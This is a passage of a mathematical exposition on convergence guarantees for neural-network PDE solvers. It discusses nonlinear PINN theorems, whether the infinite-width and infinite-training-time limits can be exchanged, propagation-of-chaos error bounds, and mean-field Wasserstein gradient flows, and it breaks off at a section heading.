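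So r_∞ is orthogonal to D_∞h for all such h. The theorem assumes that the linear equation Dh = R, with h = 0 on the boundary, has a solution for every square-integrable R, whatever the current f. Choosing h with D_∞h = r_∞ gives

|r_∞|² = (D_∞h, r_∞) = 0.

In the linear theorem, it was enough at this step that a solution u exists, because the residual A(f − u) is then in the range of A. A nonlinear residual does not have this form, so the proof needs the stronger assumption that D reaches every square-integrable function. The same argument shows that the residual is zero at every stationary point of the infinite-width loss.

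Since f and ∇f converge strongly, q(f, ∇f) does too, and r_∞ is the residual of f_∞. So f_∞ solves the equation. The theorem assumes that the solution u is unique, so every convergent subsequence has the same limit. If f did not converge to u, it would stay at least some fixed distance from u along some sequence of training times, but f would also converge to u along a subsequence of those times, which is a contradiction. Hence f and ∇f converge strongly to u and ∇u as training time goes to infinity.

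Compactness also rules out the earlier example in which the operator was always positive definite but the residual never vanished. In that example, the eigenvalue in the residual's direction shrank to zero, so the operator's limit was not positive definite. Here, every limit of the kernel is the kernel at some function f_∞, and the solvability assumption makes that kernel positive definite too.

### A fixed comparison network brings the loss to zero

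At this stage the residual converges to zero only weakly. On the pendulum's interval, consider

f = u + √2 sin(jx)/j².

For j = 100, the error in f is 0.0001 and the error in its slope is 0.01, but the error in its second derivative has size 1. The loss is therefore about ½ and stays there as j grows. The convergence proved so far allows the network to approach u in this way.

Sirignano and colleagues rule this out by tracking the movement of the hidden units. Let ζ_θ(s) be minus the integral of ξ_θ from 0 to s. In a network of width N, a unit that starts at θ moves by about N^(β−1) ζ_θ. This vanishes as N grows, but the combined effect of all units does not:

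f = E[ψ_θ · ζ_θ].

Now fix any other set of movements ζ̂_θ for which ‖ζ̂‖² = E|ζ̂_θ|² is finite. They define a comparison network f̂ = E[ψ_θ · ζ̂_θ], which does not change during training. Half the squared distance between the two sets of movements, V = ½‖ζ − ζ̂‖², obeys

dV/ds = −(D(f − f̂), r).

Suppose first that the equation is linear and f̂ is exactly the solution u. Then D(f − u) = r, so dV/ds = −|r|² = −2J. V starts at ½‖ζ̂‖² and cannot become negative, which limits the integral of 2J up to any training time S to ½‖ζ̂‖². Since J never rises, its value at time S is at most its average up to then:

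J(S) ≤ ‖ζ̂‖²/(4S).

For a nonlinear equation, D(f − u) equals r plus an error. The size of this error is at most a constant times m = |f − u| + |∇(f − u)|, because q has bounded derivatives. A further error arises if f̂ only approximates u. The products of these errors with r use up half of the decrease |r|², which leaves

J(S) ≤ ‖ζ̂‖²/(2S) + C₁ · (1/S) ∫₀ˢ m² ds + C₂ · ‖u − f̂‖²,

where the last norm includes first and second derivatives.

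Before letting S grow, we choose f̂ close enough to u to make the last term small. This fixes ‖ζ̂‖ at a finite value, however large, so the first term goes to zero as S grows. The middle term is a time average of m², which also goes to zero because m does, by the compactness argument. The loss therefore eventually falls below any positive level. Since L(f − u) = r − q(f, ∇f) + q(u, ∇u), L(f − u) also goes to zero, and the second derivatives of f converge to those of u.

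The same method does not close the gap in the neural PDE theorem, because the linearisation error there depends on the distance between the model's solution and the data. So far only weak convergence has been proved, which does not guarantee that this distance becomes small.

### Why the bound gives no general rate

There is a trade-off between the first and last terms of the bound. To approximate a single hidden unit with weights (w*, b*), the proof changes only the output weights of units that start within distance ρ of those weights. If a unit starts there with probability p, then ‖ζ̂‖² is 1/p and the squared approximation error is of order ρ².

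In d space dimensions, (w, b) has d + 1 entries, so p shrinks like ρ^(d+1). Balancing the two terms gives a bound of order S^(−2/(d+3)). In one dimension this is S^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes four times as much training time. In 20 dimensions, halving it takes about 2,900 times as much. ‖ζ̂‖² also depends on the position of the unit. With standard Gaussian starting weights, the density at distance 6 from the origin is about 66 million times lower than at the origin, and ‖ζ̂‖² grows accordingly.

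These rates apply only to solutions that are finite sums of hidden units, and they exclude the middle term. The compactness argument proves that m goes to zero but not how fast, so the full bound has no rate even for these solutions.

If some f̂ equals u exactly, then once f is close enough to u, the linearisation error is smaller than a fixed fraction of |r|, and the loss falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/S from then on. However, the proof doesn't bound the time until this happens, and many solutions don't equal any f̂. For example, with tanh units, Gaussian starting weights and a smooth χ, every comparison network is infinitely differentiable. If the pendulum's torque switches on suddenly, u″ has a jump, so no finite ζ̂ reproduces u.

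### Testing the solvability assumption

For the pendulum, the linearised equation is always solvable when k < 1. Functions that vanish at both ends satisfy |h′| ≥ |h|, so

(Dh, h) = |h′|² − k(cos(f) h, h) ≥ (1 − k)|h|².

At k = 1 the assumption fails, and training can fail too. At the starting function f = 0, the operator is Dh = −h″ − h, and integration by parts shows that Dh is orthogonal to sin x for every h that vanishes at the ends. Suppose g = c sin x with c ≠ 0. Then the starting residual is −c sin x, every ξ_θ is zero, and training never changes the infinitely wide network. Its loss stays at c²/4, although the equation has exactly one solution. Physically, the interval is half the period of a small swing, so the linearised pendulum is in resonance.

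The starting function f = 0 in this example is not a local minimum of the loss. Along f = ε sin x, the loss is about c²/4 − cε³/16 for small ε, so it decreases as ε moves away from zero in one direction. A finite network starts slightly away from f = 0 and may escape it, but this distance shrinks as the width grows.

Uniqueness of the solution therefore cannot replace the solvability assumption. For this class, however, if the linearised equation is solvable at every f, a global inverse function theorem shows that the nonlinear equation has exactly one solution for each g, so the convergence theorem's separate uniqueness assumption is redundant.

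Sirignano and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition, that q never decreases as u increases. The linearised equation is then solvable however q depends on ∇u, provided that L contains no term −d(x)u with d > 0. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the theorem applies to the pendulum for all positive k below 1 even though its term −k sin u decreases near u = 0.

### What clipping does

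Like the linear theorem, this one uses clipped gradients, and the clipping has no effect at infinite width. For each weight, Sirignano and colleagues multiply the gradient by N^β, smoothly cap the result so that its size never exceeds 2N^γ, and then divide by N^β. The cap leaves scaled gradients of size up to N^γ unchanged. The exponent γ is positive, and β + γ must be less than 1.

Clipping limits the movement of every weight over a fixed training time to a multiple of N^(β+γ−1), regardless of the size of the residual. This limit shrinks slowly as the number of units N grows. For β = 0.75 and γ = 0.2, the factor is 0.63 at 10,000 units and 0.50 at a million. Clipping also keeps the sign of each gradient entry, so the loss still never rises.

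### Well-known equations outside the theorem

Many equations that motivated these methods violate the assumptions. Bonfanti and colleagues note that the nonlinear terms of the Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations are quadratic, so they are unbounded. The table lists some common cases.

| Equation | Feature outside the class | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers, with physical time | product u ∂u/∂x, no second derivative in physical time | elliptic regularity no longer bounds f |
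| Steady Navier–Stokes | product of velocity and its gradient, several coupled unknowns | no uniform bound on f; solutions may not be unique |
| Steady Allen–Cahn | cubic term u³ − u | no uniform bound on f; D may miss some functions |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | cubic term, no second derivative in physical time | elliptic regularity no longer bounds f |
| Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman with a term \|∇u\|² | quadratic growth in ∇u | no uniform bound on f |
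| Minimal surface | ∇u multiplies the second derivatives | the kernel contains second derivatives of f, which may converge only weakly |

For the steady Allen–Cahn equation −u″ + u³ − u = 0 on an interval, whether the solution is unique also depends on the interval's length. If the interval is longer than π, the equation has nonzero solutions as well as u = 0.

An unbounded nonlinearity does not always defeat the method. Consider the steady Burgers equation −νu″ + uu′ = g on an interval, with ν > 0 and u = 0 at both ends. Multiplying −νf″ + ff′ = g + r by f and averaging removes the nonlinear term, because f²f′ is the derivative of f³/3 and f vanishes at the ends. This leaves

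ν|f′|² = (g + r, f),

which bounds f′ in mean square. In one dimension f is then bounded at every point, so ff′ and f″ are bounded in mean square too.

The linearised equation is also solvable. Its operator is Dh = (−νh′ + fh)′, so if Dh = 0, then −νh′ + fh is constant. The condition h = 0 at both ends then forces the constant and h to be zero. For an elliptic equation of this kind, this implies that Dh = R has a solution for every R. The two main obstacles to a proof are therefore absent, even though the equation does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. This calculation relies on features specific to the one-dimensional equation and does not carry over to Navier–Stokes.

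### Other guarantees for nonlinear equations

Zhao and Luo prove a weaker result for finite networks. They train only the output weights and show, for several classes of nonlinear equations, that the loss goes to infinity whenever these weights do. Since the loss falls during training, the weights stay bounded, and they converge to a stationary point by Łojasiewicz's theorem. The proof does not require a wide network, but the residual may be nonzero at the stationary point, because a finite network may be unable to produce the function h with Dh = r that the infinite-width argument uses.

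Bonfanti and colleagues prove that a Gauss–Newton flow on a finite set of points converges to a global minimum if the matrix of residual gradients keeps full rank throughout training. For nonlinear equations they have to assume full rank, because the matrix changes during training and its smallest singular value could approach zero.

Cohen and colleagues instead change the training rule. In place of the gradient of the residual, their method uses the gradient of the network's output, with the appropriate sign. At infinite width this gives df/ds = −Tr, where T has a fixed kernel that does not involve the differential equation. They assume that the equation is strongly monotone, which means in the sign convention used here that

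(f − u, r) ≥ γ|f − u|²

for some γ > 0, with a corresponding inequality for any two functions. They then prove that f converges to u in mean square along almost every sequence of training times that goes to infinity.

Their theorem requires the differential operator to be Lipschitz continuous but does not require it to be bounded, and it allows nonlinear second derivatives. It therefore covers some Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations that the 2026 theorem excludes. But this training rule need not be gradient descent on any loss, so the result does not prove that ordinary PINN training converges for those equations.

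## Can the limits of infinite width and infinite training time be exchanged?

In the convergence theorems for neural PDEs and nonlinear PINNs, the width N first goes to infinity over a fixed training time, which gives the infinite-width equations. The training time s then goes to infinity. In practice the order is reversed, because a network has a fixed number of units and trains for longer and longer. A result for one order does not automatically hold for the other.

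### Examples in which the order matters

Suppose the gap between a network of N units and its infinite-width limit were s/(N + s) after training time s. The gap would go to zero as N grows with s fixed, but to one as s grows with N fixed. With a million units, it would be about 0.001 at s = 1,000 and about 0.999 at s = 10⁹.

Gradient flow on the loss ½(ab − 1)² gives an example in which the order of the limits matters. Suppose the flow starts at (1, −1 + 1/N), which approaches (1, −1) as N grows. If N goes to infinity first, the flow starts at (1, −1) and converges to the saddle at the origin, where the loss is ½. But for every finite N, the flow starts off the line a = −b and converges to a global minimiser, where the loss is zero. The flow takes about log N units of training time to escape the saddle, or roughly 14 for N = 10⁶, so no fixed training time is long enough for all N.

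The tangent kernel can also have different limits. Take a network with linear hidden units and a single input x = 1, so that its output is f = N^(−1/2) Σ cᵢwᵢ, and suppose the output starts at zero. The kernel is K = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ² + wᵢ²), and a short calculation gives

K² = K(0)² + 4f²/N

at every training time, whatever the loss. With the squared loss and a target of 1, f stays below 1, so K hardly changes. For N = 100 and K(0) = 2, it ends at about 2.01. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f)), in contrast, has no minimiser and keeps pushing f towards infinity. K then goes to infinity at every width, although at any fixed training time it approaches K(0) as N grows. With 100 units it doubles after roughly 9 million units of training time.

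*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that the empirical kernel of a deep ReLU network trained for classification cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit for all training time. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above a positive constant, the outputs at the training points go to infinity. The weights or the hidden activations must then be unbounded, and so must some entries of the kernel. The loss can still go to zero, but a proof of this cannot treat the kernel as constant throughout training.

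### How the error bound grows with training time

For the neural PDE, Riedl and colleagues bound the expected gap between the finite-width and infinite-width adjoints by

C · (N^(−(β−½)) + N^(−(1−β)) + N^(−½)) · exp(∫ α ds).

For β = 2/3, the value used in the paper's experiments, the three powers are N^(−1/6) from the random starting output, N^(−1/3) from the movement of the weights and N^(−1/2) from having only N random units. The paper's final formula has N^(−1/3) for the first term too, but the step before it gives N^(−1/6). The first term shrinks slowly, from 0.24 for 5,000 units to 0.1 for a million.

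The exponential factor e^τ, where τ is effective time, comes from Grönwall's inequality. A small error in the source changes the solution, which changes the adjoint and therefore how the source moves next. The bound allows for these errors to reinforce each other throughout training. For α = 1/(1 + s), the factor equals 1 + s.

Ignoring the constant C, the bound's leading term, (1 + s) · N^(−1/6), is at most 0.1 only if the network has at least 10¹² units at s = 9 and 10¹⁸ at s = 99. Choosing β = ¾ balances the first two powers at N^(−1/4) and lowers these widths to 10⁸ and 10¹². At any fixed width, the bound goes to infinity as s does.

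The true bound is worse because Grönwall's inequality also puts the constant C into the exponent, so the factor is (1 + s)^C. C also grows with the length of training, because the proof uses another exponential estimate to bound the output weights.

That second source of growth is avoidable. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the total dissipation shows that the root-mean-square movement of the hidden units is at most

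N^(−(1−β)) · √(τ J(0)).

With β = 2/3, 5,000 units and a starting loss of ½, the bound is 0.13 at τ = 10. The units therefore move slowly, but the bound grows without limit as τ increases.

The first exponential factor is harder to remove, because gaps between gradient flows can grow this fast. In the saddle example, the distance from the line a = −b starts at 1/N and grows at least as fast as e^s until ab becomes positive. An estimate that holds for all training time must therefore use some further property of the problem.

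### Using the fact that the loss never rises

Sirignano and colleagues found such a property for their class of nonlinear equations. They need the finite network to be close to the infinite one at only one training time, and they do not show that it stays close.

1. The infinite-width loss goes to zero, so there is a training time S at which it is at most ε/2.
2. At this fixed time, the expected loss of a finite network converges to the infinite-width loss as N grows. There is therefore a width N₀ beyond which the two differ by at most ε/2.
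3. The finite network's own loss never rises. Its expected loss is therefore at most ε at time S and at every later time, for every width of at least N₀.

After time S, the finite network may drift away from the infinite one, but its loss cannot increase. Since ε can be any positive number, the expected loss goes to zero whichever limit is taken first.

The expectation is over the random starting weights. In step 2, a few very bad starts cannot keep the average loss high when almost every start gives a small loss, because the average of the squared starting loss is bounded and the loss never rises. A bound on the expected loss also bounds the probability of failure. If the expected loss at time S is 0.001, the probability that the loss exceeds 0.1 at time S or any later time is at most 1%.

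Step 3 also holds for the clipped gradients that this theorem uses. If Gᵢ is the partial derivative of the loss with respect to one weight and Cᵢ its clipped value, the loss changes at the rate

dJ/ds = −α N^(2β−1) Σᵢ GᵢCᵢ.

Clipping keeps the sign of each Gᵢ and never increases its absolute value, so GᵢCᵢ ≥ Cᵢ² ≥ 0. Clipping can therefore slow the decrease in the loss but cannot make the loss increase.

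For the pendulum equation with k < 1, a small loss also keeps the network close to the solution. Subtracting the equation for u from the one for f and averaging against f − u gives

|f − u| ≤ |r|/(1 − k).

With k = ½ and a loss of 0.0002, the residual has size 0.02 and the error in the angle is at most 0.04. Once training reaches this loss, the bound holds for the rest of training.

Under the theorem, the loss of a finite network may still level off at a positive value, as long as the expected value of this plateau goes to zero as width increases.

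The argument also doesn't give a usable width. S depends on how fast the infinite-width loss falls, which the compactness proof does not determine, and N₀ depends on S through another exponential estimate. If, for example, the infinite-width loss fell like s^(−1/2) and the gap were e^s · N^(−1/6), getting both below 0.05 would require S = 400 and about 10^1050 units.

### Why weak convergence is not enough

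The monotonicity argument works for any model whose loss goes to zero at infinite width, provided that finite networks converge to the limit at each fixed time and their loss never rises. Examples include ordinary regression on a continuous region and a neural PDE with a linear equation.

The first step is missing for the nonlinear neural PDE, because weak convergence does not rule out the infinite-width loss levelling off at some J(∞) > 0. The argument then shows only that, with high probability, the final loss of a very wide network is at most slightly above J(∞).

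The final loss of a finite network could be much lower than that of the infinite-width limit. In the saddle example, the final loss is zero for every finite N, but the limiting path ends at a loss of ½. When the loss never rises during training, the two orders of limits can disagree only in this direction, with the finite network reaching the lower loss. The pendulum in resonance may behave the same way.

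Weak convergence does not carry over to finite networks by this route either, because averages of the error can rise while the loss falls. Suppose the residual at time S is the earlier example √2 sin(101πx), with an average of about 0.009 and a loss of ½. If the residual later becomes the constant 0.9, the loss falls to 0.405 but the average error grows a hundredfold. Closeness at one time therefore does not guarantee that these averages stay small.

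### Bad local minima of finite networks

Finite networks can have bad local minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied sums of k ReLU units with no output weights. The inputs were Gaussian, and another network of the same form and size generated the targets, so an exact fit existed. A computer-assisted proof showed that the loss can still have non-global local minima when k is between 6 and 20. In experiments, training often ended in such minima, and more often as k grew. This happened far less often when the trained network had a few more units than the target network.

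These results do not contradict the theorem of Sirignano and colleagues. A gradient flow cannot converge to a local minimum whose loss is above the flow's current loss. Once a randomly initialised wide network has a loss below ε, the flow can no longer converge to any local minimum above ε, though such minima still exist. It may still converge to a local minimum below ε, so the loss may plateau above zero. Safran and Shamir's targets also grew with their networks, whereas the theorem keeps the equation fixed as the network gets wider.

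The inactive ReLU units behind Do and colleagues' non-convergence result show how bad local minima can exist at every width yet rarely affect training in wide networks. If every hidden unit is inactive on every training input and there is no output bias, small changes to the weights leave the output at zero. The network is then at a local minimum, which is a bad one if the targets are not zero. But if each of 50 hidden units independently has a probability of 0.1 of starting inactive on all inputs, the probability that they all do is 10^(−50).

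The monotonicity argument limits how large and how likely a failure can be when the network is wide.

### Error bounds that last longer

Some recent work bounds the gap between finite and infinitely wide networks over much longer training times. It uses the scale factor 1/N (β = 1), which lets hidden units move a long way however wide the network is. Mathematicians call such results propagation of chaos. Units that start independently at random remain almost independent during training, because each responds mainly to the average of all the others.

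Most proofs pair each hidden unit with a twin that starts with the same weights but moves as it would in the infinitely wide network. If Δ is the list of differences between the units and their twins, then approximately

dΔ/ds = DΔ − HΔ + e.

D describes how a unit's velocity depends on its own position, and it can amplify differences where the loss landscape is not convex. H describes how the units affect each other. It has no negative eigenvalues, so by itself it only shrinks Δ. The error e, of size about N^(−1/2), arises because N random units do not represent the infinite population exactly. The standard Grönwall bound assumes the largest possible amplification for every unit at every moment, so the bound grows exponentially with time.

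Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, follow the amplification of each unit separately. In their main application, units spend a long time near a saddle, but they move slowly there and the amplification is small, so the total amplification is only polynomial in training time. Up to the time T at which the infinite network has learned the target, they bound the gap by a polynomial in time and input dimension d, divided by the square root of the smaller of N and the number of examples.

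The theorem assumes that the target is itself a network with finitely many units, called teacher units, which satisfy a symmetry condition. It also assumes that the landscape is strongly convex near each teacher unit and that, on average, a small disturbance of one unit affects the others only by an amount of order 1/T. Glasgow and colleagues do not believe that all these conditions are necessary.

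They verify the conditions for targets that depend on a single direction in the input space. How long training takes to find this direction depends on the target's information exponent, the lowest degree in its Hermite expansion. For an exponent k of at least 4, the theorem requires a width of at least d^(13k), or d⁵² when k = 4. Unlike the earlier bounds, this is polynomial in d, but it is still far too large to use in practice.

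### A bound for all training times

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, remove the time limit and make no assumption about the landscape near the solution. Instead, they assume that the infinite-width loss falls fast enough. The amplification D comes from the residual, so its size is at most a constant C times √J. Over all of training, differences can therefore grow by at most the factor

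exp(C ∫ √J ds).

If J = (1 + s)^(−3), the integral is 2 and the factor is e^(2C). If J = (1 + s)^(−2), the integral is log(1 + s), so the factor is (1 + s)^C, which grows without bound. The main theorem therefore requires the loss to fall faster than s^(−2), although a weaker version covers s^(−2) itself.

A finite amplification factor is still not enough, because the error e keeps acting on the units. In one direction with a small eigenvalue λ of H, the equation is

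dX/ds = −λX + δ√λ, with X(0) = 0.

The difference in the weights, X, approaches δ/√λ, which is 10 for δ = 0.01 and λ = 10^(−6). But the difference in the output is √λ · X, which never exceeds δ. The finite and infinite networks can therefore have very different weights and nearly the same output, which is why Glasgow and Bruna bound the gap between outputs rather than between weights.

This estimate neglects higher-order terms in Δ that would eventually make it inaccurate, so they use it only up to a training time of about N^(1/6). After that, they rely on the same fact as Sirignano and colleagues, that the finite network's loss never rises. Both networks are close to the target by then and stay close to it, so they also stay close to each other.

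If the loss falls like s^(−c) with c > 2, the squared gap is at most of order N^(−c/6), which is N^(−1/2) for c = 3, and at most of order 1/N once c reaches 6. Even when all the adjustable constants take their smallest allowed value of 1, the bound for c = 3 contains d · e⁸⁰/N, so it is informative only for widths above about 10³⁴ times d.

An earlier theorem, from 2020, also bounded the gap for all time, but it took N to infinity first. Glasgow and Bruna point out that taking the limits in this order removes the troublesome higher-order terms, so the theorem gives no bound for a network of a given width.

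Their rate condition is an assumption about the infinite network, and it does not always hold. In experiments on several synthetic problems, they found that the loss often fell fast enough when the target was smooth enough. In the frozen-kernel regression examples with eigenvalues 1/k², the loss fell like s^(−3/2) or more slowly, so these examples would fail the condition. Sirignano and colleagues do not need a rate, but they bound only the loss and do not give an explicit width.

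### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size. If the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant Λ, a full gradient step of size η changes the loss by at most

−η(1 − ηΛ/2) |∇J|².

The loss therefore still never rises if η is below 2/Λ, and the last step of the monotonicity argument holds. Larger steps can overshoot. For the loss ½Λθ², a step size of 3/Λ takes θ to −2θ and quadruples the loss.

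Glasgow and Bruna's theorem covers steps of finite size η and a finite number n of training examples. Up to constants and logarithms, these add terms of order √η and (d/n)^(1/4) to the squared gap, so halving the first term requires steps four times smaller and halving the second requires 16 times as many examples. For networks that fit a finite dataset, Du and colleagues had already used the first-exit argument to prove that gradient descent with finite steps converges.

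### Minibatch noise

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random sample, or minibatch, so the loss can rise. For example, with the loss ½θ², gradient errors of variance 1 and a constant step size of 0.1, the average loss settles near 0.026 instead of going to zero. Noise can also raise a network's loss back above that of a bad local minimum.

Exact monotonicity is more than the argument needs, however. If noise can raise the expected loss after time S by at most some amount δ at every width, the same steps give a final bound of ε + δ. Decreasing step sizes make this plausible. If V bounds the variance of the gradient error, steps of size γₘ can raise the expected loss after step n by at most

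½ΛV Σ γₘ², with m running from n to infinity,

once the steps are small enough. For γₘ = 1/m and n = 10,000, this is about 0.00005 · ΛV. To complete the proof, one would have to bound Λ and V independently of the width, after accounting for the width-dependent learning rate, and show that noisy training has the same infinite-width limit.

Sirignano and colleagues leave stochastic gradient descent to future research. This is a significant gap for the deep Galerkin method, which draws new random points at every step. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved convergence with minibatches for very wide deep ReLU networks trained on finite datasets.

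Adding Gaussian noise to every update can help control the gap between finite and infinite width. Several theorems reviewed by Glasgow and Bruna bound this gap for all training times. They assume a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which makes the distribution of the weights converge exponentially fast. But the rate in this inequality is often so small that training must run for an exponentially long time.

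### Adam

Adam departs further from gradient flow because it rescales each gradient and averages gradients over past steps. The loss can rise even without noise. For example, if the loss is ½θ² with θ = 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, Adam's first step moves θ to about −0.009, which multiplies the loss by 81.

The rescaling also means that weights do not necessarily move less in wider networks, so the frozen-kernel equation no longer describes training. The monotonicity argument would therefore need a new infinite-width limit and a replacement for the rule that the loss never rises. The theorems of Riedl and colleagues, Sirignano and colleagues, and Glasgow and Bruna do not cover Adam.

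## What is known when the hidden units themselves move far during training?

The theorems for neural PDEs and PINNs scale the network's output by N^(−β) with β < 1, so each hidden unit barely moves when the network is wide. At β = 1, which theorists call the mean-field scaling, the output is an average over units:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

When β = 1, the derivative of the network's output with respect to each output weight cᵢ is of order 1/N. The usual factor N^(2β−1) = N in the learning rate cancels this, so each weight moves at a speed that does not shrink as the width N grows. The hidden units can then change what they respond to, but the tangent kernel changes with them, so proofs that rely on a fixed kernel no longer apply. Existing theorems for this regime assume that training converges, that noise is added to it, or that it starts close to a solution.

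### A network as a distribution of units

Write ω = (w, b) for a unit's incoming weights and σ_ω(x) for its response σ(w·x + b). As N grows, the list of units becomes a probability distribution μ over pairs (c, ω), and the output becomes the expectation f = E[cσ_ω]. With the squared loss J = ½|r|² and a constant learning rate, every unit obeys

dc/ds = −g(ω) and dω/ds = −c∇g(ω), where g(ω) = (r, σ_ω).

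The function g measures how strongly the residual correlates with the response of a unit at ω. Each unit moves downhill on the potential c·g(ω), which is the same for all units and changes with the residual.

To describe the motion of μ as a gradient flow, we need a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired units, over all ways of pairing the units of one distribution with those of the other. The Wasserstein gradient flow moves the units so that the loss falls as fast as possible for a given root-mean-square speed. It moves units continuously and never removes them in one place and creates them in another.

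The loss is convex in μ, because mixing two distributions averages their outputs. In the two-parameter example, averaging the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gave a worse point, but a wide network with half its units at each solution still has zero loss.

Even with convexity, a stationary distribution may not be optimal, because the flow can only move existing units. A distribution is stationary if the potential has zero slope at every unit present. It is optimal only if adding a unit anywhere could not lower the loss, which requires g(ω) = 0 for every ω. A tanh network with all its weights at zero is stationary for any target, but in general it is not optimal.

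The dissipation shows the same difficulty:

Q = E[g(ω)² + c²|∇g(ω)|²] = (r, T_μ r).

The operator T_μ has the same formula as the frozen kernel operator, except that the expectation is taken over the current units instead of the initial ones. If the units cluster together, T_μ can lose its positive eigenvalues, so proving that Q goes to zero would not be enough to establish even weak convergence.

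### A few units can rescue the rest

Suppose each unit has two weights a and b, the output is the average of ab over all units, and the target is 1. The sum a + b grows and the difference a − b shrinks as long as the output is below the target. If every unit starts at (1, −1), all of them converge to the origin and the loss tends to ½.

If 1% of the units start at (1, 1) instead, they grow about tenfold, to (10.05, 10.05), while the other 99% shrink to about (0.10, −0.10). The output reaches 1 and the loss goes to zero. The small group grows because at the origin, where the residual is −1, the potential is −ab, which units with positive ab can lower without limit by moving outwards.

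In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) proved that if the starting distribution covers enough of the parameter space and the Wasserstein gradient flow converges in W₂, the flow's limit is a global minimiser.

### The escape argument

Petit and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution μ* that is not optimal, and let g* be the function g at μ*. Since the loss is convex, g* cannot be zero everywhere. An escape region is a set of weights with non-empty interior in which, for some η > 0, units keep a potential of at most −η as long as the distribution stays close to μ*.

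1. The output weight of a unit in the region grows, because d(c²/2)/ds = −c·g(ω) ≥ η.
2. The starting distribution gives positive probability to every open set, and the flow preserves this property. Some fraction m of the units is therefore in the region when the flow comes close to μ*.
3. From then on, the average of c² over all units is at least 2ηm times the elapsed training time, so it goes to infinity.
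4. Convergence in W₂ keeps this average bounded, which is a contradiction.

With η = 0.1 and m = 1%, for example, the average of c² is at least 20 after 10,000 units of training time.

The hard part is showing that an escape region exists. For bounded activations such as tanh and a single output, it consists of units whose output weight c and incoming weights ω satisfy c ≥ c₀ > 0 and g*(ω) ≤ −η₀. The output weights of these units keep growing because g is negative. Their incoming weights move downhill on g, so they cannot leave the region through the boundary g* = −η₀. They stay inside under small changes of g only if the slope of g* is nonzero everywhere on that boundary.

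By Sard's theorem, almost every level of a sufficiently smooth function has this property. But g* is an integral over the data, and Petit and colleagues do not see how to guarantee even one suitable level in general, so they assume that one exists. Chizat and Bach consider the condition purely technical.

Chizat and Bach do not require the starting distribution to cover the whole parameter space. For sigmoid units, all output weights may start at zero if the incoming weights cover every possible value, a condition no finite network meets exactly. For ReLU units, they had to replace each weight by its signed square, because the kink in ReLU makes the gradient discontinuous in the original parameterisation.

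In their experiments, modest widths were enough. When four ReLU units generated the target, training failed with 5 units but succeeded with 10 and with 100. They also tested fixing the incoming weights on a grid and training only the output weights, which is a convex problem. The number of units this convex method needs grows exponentially with dimension, while training the incoming weights too required only slightly more units than the target contained.

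### Why convergence remains an assumption

The escape argument proves that the flow cannot stay near any one non-optimal distribution forever. It does not exclude a flow that repeatedly leaves such a distribution and returns to it, or one whose units diverge to infinity.

Łojasiewicz's theorem implies that a bounded gradient flow converges when the loss is analytic and has finitely many parameters, but it does not extend in general to flows of distributions. Chizat and Bach describe non-convergence of a bounded flow as unexpected, but say they could not rule it out under interesting assumptions. They cite the spiral gully of Absil, Mahony and Andrews as a counterexample to convergence. Petit and colleagues mention a general principle that gives conditions under which Wasserstein flows approach the set of stationary distributions. Nobody has yet applied this principle to neural networks, and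 showing that a flow approaches stationary distributions would not show that they are global minimisers.

The assumption must fail for some targets. Suppose the target has a jump and the units are tanh. If the average of c² is finite, the output E[cσ_ω] is continuous, so no such distribution fits the target exactly, although the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero. This means the loss has no global minimiser, so the flow cannot converge in W₂ if the theorem's other conditions hold. The loss may still go to zero, but the theorem does not cover this case.

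The existence of the infinite-time limit is thus a hypothesis here, whereas Riedl and colleagues prove weak convergence for the neural PDE.

When the assumption holds, the result extends to finite networks. Petit and colleagues show that, for every ε > 0, a sufficiently wide network ends with a loss within ε of the infimum. The monotonicity argument for nonlinear PINNs also applies here.

### More activations and attention layers

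The original theorem covered essentially only activations like ReLU, whose output doubles when all incoming weights double, and bounded activations in networks with a single output. The 2026 paper by Petit and colleagues adds smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, and networks with several outputs. It also corrects the earlier proof for bounded activations. When incoming weights are very large, small changes in them hardly affect a bounded unit's output, so the slope of g can vanish far from the origin. The new proof requires changes in this slope to be small even when multiplied by the size of the weights.

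The paper constructs three kinds of escape region, with different requirements.

| Activations | Outputs | Data | Condition at every non-optimal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, tanh, softsign | one | continuous density that decays fast enough | g has a suitable nonzero level |
| GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU, softplus, logsigmoid | one or more | has a density | the limiting form of the potential for large weights has a suitable nonzero level |
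| sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, Mish, softplus, logsigmoid | one or more | finite datasets allowed | \|g\|² has a non-degenerate local maximum |

The problem is harder with several outputs because c is then a vector. With one output, the sign of c decides whether the incoming weights move up or down on g, and a growing output weight keeps its sign. A vector can also rotate, which changes the potential that the incoming weights follow. The non-degeneracy condition in the last row solves this by assigning a preferred set of incoming weights to each direction of c. Units near that set are pulled back towards it as c turns.

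The same arguments apply to a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. Each attention head forms a weighted average of the input vectors, called tokens, and multiplies it by a value matrix V. A score matrix A determines the weights in the average. V corresponds to the output weight, A to the incoming weights, and the number of heads to the width. For tokens with more than one component, the theorem requires the non-degeneracy condition.

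In practice, A is a product of two matrices, which training adjusts separately. Petit and colleagues train A directly, because the gradients of the separate matrices violate their regularity assumptions. They also allow Gaussian starting weights, whereas Chizat and Bach required some or all of the starting weights to be bounded. All of these results still assume convergence in W₂.

### Noise gives convergence and a rate

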